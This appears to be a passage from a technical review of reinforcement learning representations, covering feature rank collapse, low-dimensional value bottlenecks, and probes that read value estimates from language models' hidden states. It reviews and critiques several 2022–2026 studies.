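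Inactive units probably explain the link between low rank and poor play. A unit that outputs zero for every input adds nothing to the rank, so a layer of 512 units with 400 inactive ones has an effective rank of at most 112. High learning rates and small batches produce more inactive units. If enough units become inactive, the agent plays badly and the rank is low, but the low rank is then a sign of the problem rather than its cause. Tanh units do not become inactive in this way, which explains why rank is less informative for them.

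Gulcehre and colleagues also found that the timing of a low rank matters. In a typical offline run with rectified units, the effective rank falls within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent is learning simple behaviour. This early fall does no apparent harm, and the rank then rises as the agent learns to play well. If training continues long enough, the rank may collapse again, this time with many inactive units and often a collapse in performance. A low rank can therefore mean that an agent has barely started training or that it has trained for too long.

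Several comparisons separate rank from performance more directly:

- Agents trained to copy the recorded actions had a much higher rank than deep Q-networks trained on the same data, but lower scores. They also coped less well when Gulcehre and colleagues shifted or rescaled the screen.
- An additional training task prevented the rank from collapsing when it had a large weight, but made the agents play worse.
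- In another experiment, they froze an agent partway through training and let a copy continue to learn from the frozen agent's games. When the copy learned from observed returns, its rank rose, but its performance still fell.

Feature rank also collapsed at high learning rates in agents trained to copy actions, although this training involves no bootstrapping. Bootstrapping makes collapse more likely but is not its only possible cause. Kumar and colleagues had not claimed that low rank by itself causes bad play, so the two studies conflict less than it may seem. The earlier study found a real failure in a common kind of network, whose main symptom, low rank, proved unreliable elsewhere in the later study.

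In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) measured six properties of learned features, including sparsity and orthogonality, in more than 25,000 combinations of agent and task. Their agents learned from images to reach one goal in a navigation task, and the researchers then tested how well the same features supported learning to reach other goals. Transfer is a more demanding test than the score on the original task, because features that encode little more than the old value function are of little use for a new one. But a common cause of the kind that Gulcehre and colleagues found could still explain a relationship between a measured property and transfer.

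### Forcing the features through a few dimensions

If many agents play well with a low rank, perhaps they need only a few dimensions. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tested this by building the limit into the network. The encoder produces D activations z, and a fixed matrix B reduces them to k numbers:

h = Bᵀz, with BᵀB = I

The condition on B means that its k columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Todorov and Sabatelli choose B at random before training and never change it. The value and policy outputs receive only h.

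Their theory assumes *linear realizability*, which means that the optimal values are exactly linear in some features φ(s). That is, V*(s) = Θφ(s), where the matrix Θ has one row per output. They prove that any bottleneck with k ≥ r, where r is the rank of Θ, can still represent the optimal values. The proof factors Θ into a D-to-r map followed by an r-to-output map. The encoder's last layer learns the first map, rotated so that B passes it on intact, and the output layer learns the second.

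They also prove that the bottleneck does not distort training. Let W be the encoder's last layer and A = BᵀW the combined map into the bottleneck. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to A, the gradient with respect to W is BG. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore changes A to

Bᵀ(W − ηBG) = A − ηBᵀBG = A − ηG

which is the same step as if the network had trained A directly. A random matrix without perpendicular columns would leave the factor BᵀB in place and stretch some directions more than others. When Todorov and Sabatelli tried such a matrix on a simulated humanoid, the features grew rapidly and the agent performed worse. The exact equivalence holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately and which they used in at least their multi-task experiment.

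In two classic control problems, two dimensions were enough to match an agent without a bottleneck, while one was not. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, one to three dimensions were enough in most cases. The results for larger tasks varied much more:

| Task | Encoder width | Too few dimensions | Enough dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk (Atari) | 512 | 1 | 2 |
| Battle Zone (Atari) | 512 | 4 | 8 |
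| Name This Game (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Phoenix (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher (robot control) | 256 | 2 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah (robot control) | 256 | 4 | 14 |
| Pusher (robot control) | 256 | 2 | 16 |
| Humanoid (robot control) | 256 | 6 | 18 |

The last column lists sizes at which performance had recovered, though smaller sizes might also work. On ten robot manipulation tasks learned together, an agent with a 24-dimensional bottleneck performed slightly better than the ordinary agent.

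### What the bottleneck results do and do not test

Todorov and Sabatelli interpret recovery at a small k as indirect evidence that deep networks learn features in which values are approximately linear and low-rank. They acknowledge that they cannot verify this assumption directly or rule out other explanations, but there are stronger reasons to doubt their interpretation.

For a state value, Θ has a single row, so its rank is 1 for any task (or 0 if every value is zero). An encoder can always satisfy the assumption by computing V* and outputting it as one feature. The proposition therefore implies that one dimension is enough to represent the value in both Reacher and Humanoid. The agents in these tasks needed more dimensions, but their policies used the same bottleneck, and the proposition covers only values. The agents' value outputs also had further non-linear layers, so a good result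 would not show that value is linear in h.

For action values, Θ has one row per action. With two actions, its rank can be 2, which is consistent with the failure of a one-dimensional bottleneck in the pole-balancing task. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so 18 dimensions are always enough to represent its action values. If Phoenix and Q*bert need more than that, the cause must be how the network learns, not the rank of Θ. The published results include no sizes between 8 and 128, so they don't show whether these games need more than 18 dimensions.

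Todorov and Sabatelli applied layer normalization after the bottleneck in the Atari networks, which further complicates the Double Dunk result. This step subtracts the average of the k numbers and divides by their standard deviation. With k = 1, the result is always zero, so the agent cannot respond to the screen, and its failure is not evidence of how many dimensions the game needs. With k = 2, the result is almost always close to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the bottleneck passes on little more than one of two values. The k = 2 agent still matches the ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary agent's performance on this game requires very little information about the screen.

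The most important limitation is that the encoder was trained with the bottleneck in place, so it could learn from the start to put everything useful into h. The results therefore show that a small representation can be learned for these tasks, but not that an ordinary agent has one. Testing that would require training an agent without a bottleneck, freezing its encoder and then removing dimensions.

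For a linear readout, part of the answer to that test is already known, because removing the directions that have zero weight in the readout leaves every value unchanged. It is not yet known what those directions contain or whether the agent needs them to learn later value functions. The random-feature experiment of Lyle and colleagues suggests that having spare directions at the last layer is not enough for that later learning.

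Todorov and Sabatelli's measurements support the caution about rank. Their ordinary agents often learned successfully with an effective rank far below the width of the layer. When they trained the projection with the rest of the network, one configuration on Phoenix failed completely, and its effective rank dropped sharply at the same time. So a sudden fall in rank during a single run is a useful warning, particularly alongside a count of inactive units, but a low rank on its own is not.

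### Why rank says nothing about meaning

Singular values describe the shape of the cloud of feature vectors and don't depend on which vector belongs to which state. If the rows of a trained Breakout agent's feature matrix were shuffled, so that each screen received another screen's features, every singular value would stay the same, and so would all three kinds of rank. But the features would no longer match the ball, paddle and bricks on the screen, and the readout's values would be wrong for most screens.

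Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't make the learned features easy to interpret either. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, Todorov and Sabatelli could plot everything the output layers received without using t-SNE. In Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, the states formed a thin curved band, and the agent moved along it from low to high values during an episode. With three dimensions, the states stayed close to a two-dimensional surface, and the small variation in the third direction had little to do with value. Todorov and Sabatelli described the learned axes as largely uninterpretable because neither axis of the two-dimensional bottleneck corresponded to anything recognizable in the task, such as a joint angle.

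## Value readouts in language models

Reinforcement learning is also a common way to train language models, and the definition of value carries over. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, V(s) is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from s. An action only adds a token, and no reward comes before the end, so Q(s,a) is the value of the text with token a added.

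Many language models have no value output, but researchers in 2026 found that simple predictors could estimate something close to value from the models' hidden activations. This finding does not establish whether the models use that information.

### Value heads and probes

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a list of numbers called the *hidden state* h for every token position. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states and adds it to them. After the last layer, a linear map called the *unembedding* produces one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

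A *value head* is another linear map, from the hidden state h at each token to a single number. It is the readout w·φ(s) + b with h in place of φ(s).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists the value head among a transformer's standard prediction heads. Putting the head on the policy model itself gives an actor-critic agent with a shared encoder, but often the head sits on a separate model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the critic in PPO as a second model on the scale of the policy, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training. One comparison in the paper uses a critic that starts as a copy of the policy model and computes V = σ(w·h), where σ is the sigmoid function. Because of the sigmoid, the features' contributions add up to the log-odds of success rather than its probability.

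A value head's training error also adjusts the layers below it so that a weighted sum of their features better predicts value. Training a probe on a model without a value head does not change the model's layers. A linear probe's output splits into feature contributions as exactly as a value head's does, but these contributions explain a number that the model itself never computes. An earlier study, posted on an online forum, similarly looked for value estimates in the policy network of a Pong agent.

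### A few coordinates that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for value in single coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons. Their probe is not linear. It is a two-layer network with rectified units, and they trained it by temporal differences on the model's own answers. For each token, the error is

δ = γ · V(text with the token) − V(text without it)

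After the last token, the error is the reward minus the last value. Training reduces the sum of the squared errors. Xu and colleagues preferred this to predicting the final reward directly because they thought direct prediction could rely on fixed properties of the question.

Training has to treat the later value as a fixed target, as in ordinary temporal-difference learning. Suppose that γ = 1 and the first token is equally likely to guarantee success or failure. The true values are 0.5 before the token and 1 or 0 after it. If training could adjust all three estimates to minimize the squared errors, it would settle on 0.5 before the token and 0.75 or 0.25 after it, which understates how much the token matters.

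To find the important coordinates, Xu and colleagues added up the absolute weights from each one into the probe's first layer and removed those with the smallest totals. They tested the pruned probe at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher score than one it gets wrong, and is 0.5 for random scores. In early layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC barely fell when fewer than 1% of the coordinates remained. They call these remaining coordinates *value neurons*.

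A few coordinates are enough for the probe, but the discarded ones might predict success equally well, because many coordinates can carry the same information. The predictions are also only modestly accurate. Across four other models and two sets of questions, the average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets. Xu and colleagues reported their own method at its best pruning ratio, which favours it. Predictions made at the end of the answer were more accurate, with an AUC mostly above 0.8.

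They then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems without any edit. The table shows the percentage it solved after each edit.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
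| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

The next-token neurons came from applying the same selection procedure to a probe that predicts the next token instead of the reward. The last two columns use other rankings of importance, one based on the model's weights and one on Wanda, a published pruning method.

Zeroing the value neurons damages the model far more than the other edits do. But losing a value estimate should not cause a fall to 1.2%, since a model without that estimate should still be able to do arithmetic. The selected coordinates may carry something that all the later layers need. They may have been selected because their activations are very large. Gradient steps change a probe's first-layer weights in proportion to their inputs, so such coordinates could gain large weights whatever the probe predicts. Xu and colleagues list this as an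 open confound. Their next-token probe provides some evidence against it. The same bias should have made both probes select similar coordinates, but the two selections overlapped by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the damage is specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points. On two tests of factual recall, one score rose by 3.6 points and the other fell by 3.0. But a reasoning answer is usually much longer than a recalled fact, so a damaged model has more opportunities to go wrong. A test with long answers that need little reasoning would show whether the larger drop comes from answer length or from damage specific to reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe these interventions as preliminary.

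The evidence also does not justify calling the coordinates neurons. The argument for treating the units of a rectified layer as natural axes does not apply here, because no rectifier acts on the hidden state itself. The selected coordinates overlapped across datasets far more than expected by chance, but a single stable direction spread unevenly over the coordinates would produce the same overlap.

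A second probe predicted the temporal-difference error of each paragraph, which Xu and colleagues estimated by sampling many continuations. They named the coordinates this probe uses *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. When the probe chose among four candidates for each next step, three models solved 72.3% of MATH500 on average, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. Because the probe chooses from outside the model, the gain doesn't depend on whether the model itself uses the signal.

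### Estimating value from the actor's own hidden states

Choi and colleagues put a probe to work during training. Policy-gradient methods multiply each response's update by its reward minus a *baseline*, and a good baseline is the value of the prompt. GRPO, a widely used method without a critic, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward. This leaves room for fewer prompts. In a batch of B responses with m per prompt, the covariance of the update is

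(Σ_w + mΣ_b) / B

where Σ_w is the variation among responses to the same prompt and Σ_b the variation between prompts. With equally good baselines, more responses per prompt therefore make the update noisier. Their method, POISE, needs only two responses per prompt and no second model, because it predicts the baseline from activations that the policy model has already computed.

For Qwen3-4B, the estimator receives two 2,560-number averages of hidden states from layer 19, one over the last ten tokens of the prompt and one over the last ten tokens of the reasoning. Three more inputs measure entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about each next token. A ridge regression maps these 5,123 numbers to a value. Its training target is the success rate of *other* responses to the same prompt, so it learns how likely the model is to solve the problem, not whether the current response is correct.

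On held-out mathematics prompts, the ridge estimator's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the success rate over eight responses. Seven multilayer probes had correlations between 0.754 and 0.814, though two of them had a slightly lower average error than the ridge estimator (0.117 for the best, against 0.124). The non-linear probes therefore improved little on a weighted sum. This doesn't prove that the relationship is linear, because POISE stores only 4,096 training examples, fewer than the number of inputs. With so little data, a flexible network can predict worse than a linear model even if the true relationship is curved.

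The inputs matter as much as the shape of the probe:

| Input to the linear estimator | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Response length | 0.494 |
| Hidden states at the end of the prompt | 0.569 |
| Entropy | 0.780 |
| Hidden states at the end of the reasoning | 0.821 |
| Both sets of hidden states and entropy | 0.834 |

Three entropy numbers predict value almost as well as thousands of hidden activations, so much of the readable value may simply be the model's uncertainty about its next words. Choi and colleagues obtained correlations between 0.807 and 0.834 with hidden states from each of 18 layers, but the estimator always had the entropy inputs too. The high correlation for layer 1 is therefore only a small improvement over entropy alone.

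Most of the accuracy also depends on seeing an attempt at the problem. The full estimator had a higher correlation than a separately trained critic in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but that critic saw only the prompt. On Qwen3-4B and the same mathematics dataset, the critic reached a correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.569 for the linear estimator using prompt states alone. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that training a whole encoder for value still helps when both methods see only the prompt.

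Using an attempt creates a difficulty for training. A baseline b leaves the average update unchanged only if it does not depend on the response y that it is subtracted from, because then

E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b ∇Σ π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

If the estimator takes as input a response that is going well, it predicts a high value, which cancels most of the credit the response should receive. POISE therefore computes each response's baseline from the other response to the same prompt. When Choi and colleagues computed the baseline from the response itself, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

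The main experiments used two models trained on six kinds of task and averaged the scores on 17 benchmarks. RLOO uses two responses per prompt and takes the actual reward of the other response as each response's baseline. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, uses eight responses per prompt.

| Model | Before training | RLOO | DAPO | PPO with a separate critic | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.16 | 56.42 | 56.75 | 57.24 | 58.10 |
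| OLMo-3-7B | 34.79 | 48.32 | 47.96 | 49.33 | 49.92 |

The lead over RLOO is the clearest evidence that the value estimate helps, since the two methods differ only in the baseline. The lead over PPO is less than a point, but POISE achieves it without a critic model. The estimator stayed accurate while the policy changed because POISE refits it at every step. In the mathematics experiment, the score was 46.3 with an estimator that used only the entropy inputs, compared with 50.1 for the full estimator, so the hidden states add useful information beyond uncertainty. None of these results requires the language model to use its own value estimate when it generates a token.

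### When a probe's score is a value

Predicting success is not quite the same as estimating value. Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, so that V(s) = E[Y | s]. The best possible probe on the hidden states h computes E[Y | h]. The text s determines h, so

E[Y | h] = E[V(s) | h]

The probe's score is therefore the average value of all the texts that lead to the same hidden states. If two equally common texts have values of 0.9 and 0.1 but the same hidden states, the probe gives both 0.5. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) state in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that the score equals the value only when the hidden states the probe reads keep all the text's information about the final outcome. The probe must also come close to the best possible one, which a linear probe may be unable to do.

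They tested how well such scores work on hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they returned to many points in the reasoning and sampled new continuations to estimate the chance of success. A wrong answer was a *near miss* if this chance was above 10% at the last step, even if it had dipped earlier. In the other cases, the chance fell to 10% or less partway through and stayed there. Near misses therefore have a higher value at the end of the reasoning by definition, apart from sampling error.

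A probe trained on final correctness ranked these cases in the wrong order. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored the answer that had become unrecoverable partway through above the near miss in 76% of random pairs. It gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the unrecoverable answers, compared with 47% of near misses. The probe was still well calibrated over all answers and separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.81. Wrong answers were a minority, so the probe could be badly wrong about which of them were recoverable and still be well calibrated overall.

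A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of sampled continuations, preferred the unrecoverable answer in only 40% of pairs. It used the same hidden states as the first, so those states contain at least some of the missing information. Subhnil and colleagues also changed other parts of the training design, so the new targets may not be the only reason for the improvement. Both probes are still far less accurate than true values, which would rank the pairs almost perfectly.

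The hidden states also added little information beyond the text itself. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the first probe. No single probe was more accurate than a rule based on the length of the reasoning at locating the step where an answer became unrecoverable.

By this standard, the AUC that Xu and colleagues report is weak evidence of value, because any score that tends to be higher for easier questions will get a high AUC. Choi and colleagues use a more direct test, comparing predictions with measured success rates. Their test covers the value of the prompt, but not of each step in the answer.

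### Values that the policy does not follow

Even an accurate value may have no effect on what a model does. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Represented but Not Used*, using three language models acting as agents. In the Grid environment, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5×5 map. It can see only the four adjacent cells, but it keeps a record of the cells it has seen. In the WebShop environment, it searches a simulated shop for a product that matches an instruction.

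The agents often failed in Grid by repeating themselves. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 12.6% of maps and went back and forth between two actions at some point on 81.2%. It could have lost track of the map, misjudged its options, or judged them correctly but still chosen badly. Luo and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the observed map with very high accuracy, so the model probably had not lost track of it.

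They then fitted linear probes to predict how good each action was. In Grid, the target was the negative of the shortest distance to the goal after each move, with unseen cells counted as free. This is not the value of the agent's own policy, because the agent might never take the shortest path. In WebShop, the target was the value of the model's own policy, measured as the average reward over 40 continuations that the model produced after clicking on each product. The WebShop probe was used to predict which of two products was the better click.

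The table shows how often the probe and the model picked the better action, as percentages of the states tested. The totals follow from the joint results Luo and colleagues report.

| Environment and model | Probe right | Model right | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9 | 41.4 | 58.3 | 1.8 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7 | 62.3 | 37.5 | 0.1 |
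| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2 | 64.2 | 34.2 | 0.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3 | 48.7 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 55.2 | 39.8 | 12.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 80.2 | 49.9 | 39.8 | 9.5 |

If a model's choices drew on the information that the probe reads, the model should be right more often when the probe is right. The WebShop rows show almost no sign of this. Qwen2.5-7B was right in 48% of the states where the probe was right and 53% of those where the probe was wrong. The figures were 52% and 72% for GPT-OSS-20B, and 50% and 48% for Qwen2.5-32B.

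The probes, rather than the models, may have computed these values. Luo and colleagues compared the Grid probe with Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns to the goal and ignores obstacles. When a known obstacle forced a detour, the probe gave the right order and Manhattan distance gave the wrong one, so the probe was not simply reading out Manhattan distance. But it could still be computing the value itself, by combining facts about obstacles and position that the model stores separately and never combines.

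### Why readable does not mean used

A model's preference between two tokens, like a deep Q-network's preference between two actions, depends only on the difference between their output weights, while a probe can use any direction. Luo and colleagues tested the connection between the probe and the preference by moving hidden states along the probe's direction and measuring how the preference changed. Edits of the size the probe implied hardly changed it. Larger edits worked at some layers, but not consistently.

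The models may still use value. Suppose the hidden state is h = (v + n, n), where v is the value of an action and n is something unrelated. The readout h₁ − h₂ recovers v exactly. If the model's preference for the action is h₁ + h₂, which equals v + 2n, then the preference depends on both v and n.

| Change to h | Change in decoded value | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Along the readout, (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
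| As h changes when only v rises, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The edit along the readout has no effect, even though the preference depends on v. The readout subtracts the second coordinate only to cancel n, so the edit moves that coordinate, while a real change in value would not. This model could also choose badly while responding to value, because n can outweigh v. So when a model chooses badly despite a good probe, it may be ignoring value or using it too weakly.

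Luo and colleagues' second method resembles the bottom row. They took pairs of cases that differ in value and used regression to learn how the hidden states usually differ between them. Editing hidden states by these differences, which they call Natural Value Transport, shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size and edits learned from shuffled pairs did not.

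They then used the probe to pick an action and the learned edit to push the model towards it. On 100 test maps in Grid, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 14% to 30% and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 59% to 68%. In WebShop, the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Part of the improvement in Grid may come from a separate rule that replaced impossible moves with the probe's best valid one.

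Better behaviour after an edit doesn't show that value is the cause. In Grid, each pair showed the same situation with one cell marked as blocked or free, so the learned edit may encode that a path is blocked. The model could then avoid that path without representing any value. A better test would use pairs with different obstacles but equal values and check whether the edit still works.

### Does a linear output layer make values linear?

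The success of linear probes is surprising in a network with many non-linear layers. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes it necessary. They assume that

- each layer adds its output to the hidden state;
- attention heads, which move information between positions, and the unembedding read the hidden state through linear maps;
- the same weights apply at every position;
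- the logits come from a linear output layer.

Their theorem concerns *communicable* features. Such a feature takes the same value in at least two different contexts, and some fixed weighted sum of the logits is a function of its value in every context. The logits are linear in h, so this weighted sum equals w·h for a fixed vector w. If the weighted sum must be the same in two contexts, their h vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. The information relevant to the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

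The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definition. A communicable feature is linearly readable by assumption, and the theorem adds that the same direction works everywhere, which the fixed weights already imply. The theorem cannot show that value, or any other particular feature, must be communicable.

The definition also does not require the model to use the feature. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so the projection of the last hidden state onto any direction can generally be written as a weighted sum of the logits. A value probe at that layer therefore counts as reading through the unembedding even if the model never computes that sum.

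The output layer does need some information related to value. Xu and colleagues start from an idealized policy that balances reward against randomness. With a temperature τ that controls the randomness, its probabilities satisfy

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

They take this as a reason to expect a capable model to represent value internally. But the right-hand side contains only the action's advantage. The ideal probabilities are the same whether every possible token leads to success or every one leads to failure. The logits must distinguish better tokens from worse ones, but they need not depend on whether the question is easy or hopeless, which is what a value probe at the end of a prompt is meant to predict.

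When a model's output layer is non-linear, its hidden states can contain information that a linear probe can't reliably read. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a non-linear network in place of its linear output layer. In one run, the non-linear network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded too.

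The same could happen to a value that only the later layers of a language model use. Those layers contain non-linear networks, which can use information that no single weighted sum recovers. So a linear probe could miss a value that guides the model's choices, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found.

A trained value head is a linear readout of value, so if its predictions are accurate, value (or its log-odds, with a sigmoid) must be a weighted sum of the features. Without such a head, the architecture doesn't guarantee that value can be read linearly, and the evidence that it can comes from measurements like those of Choi and colleagues.
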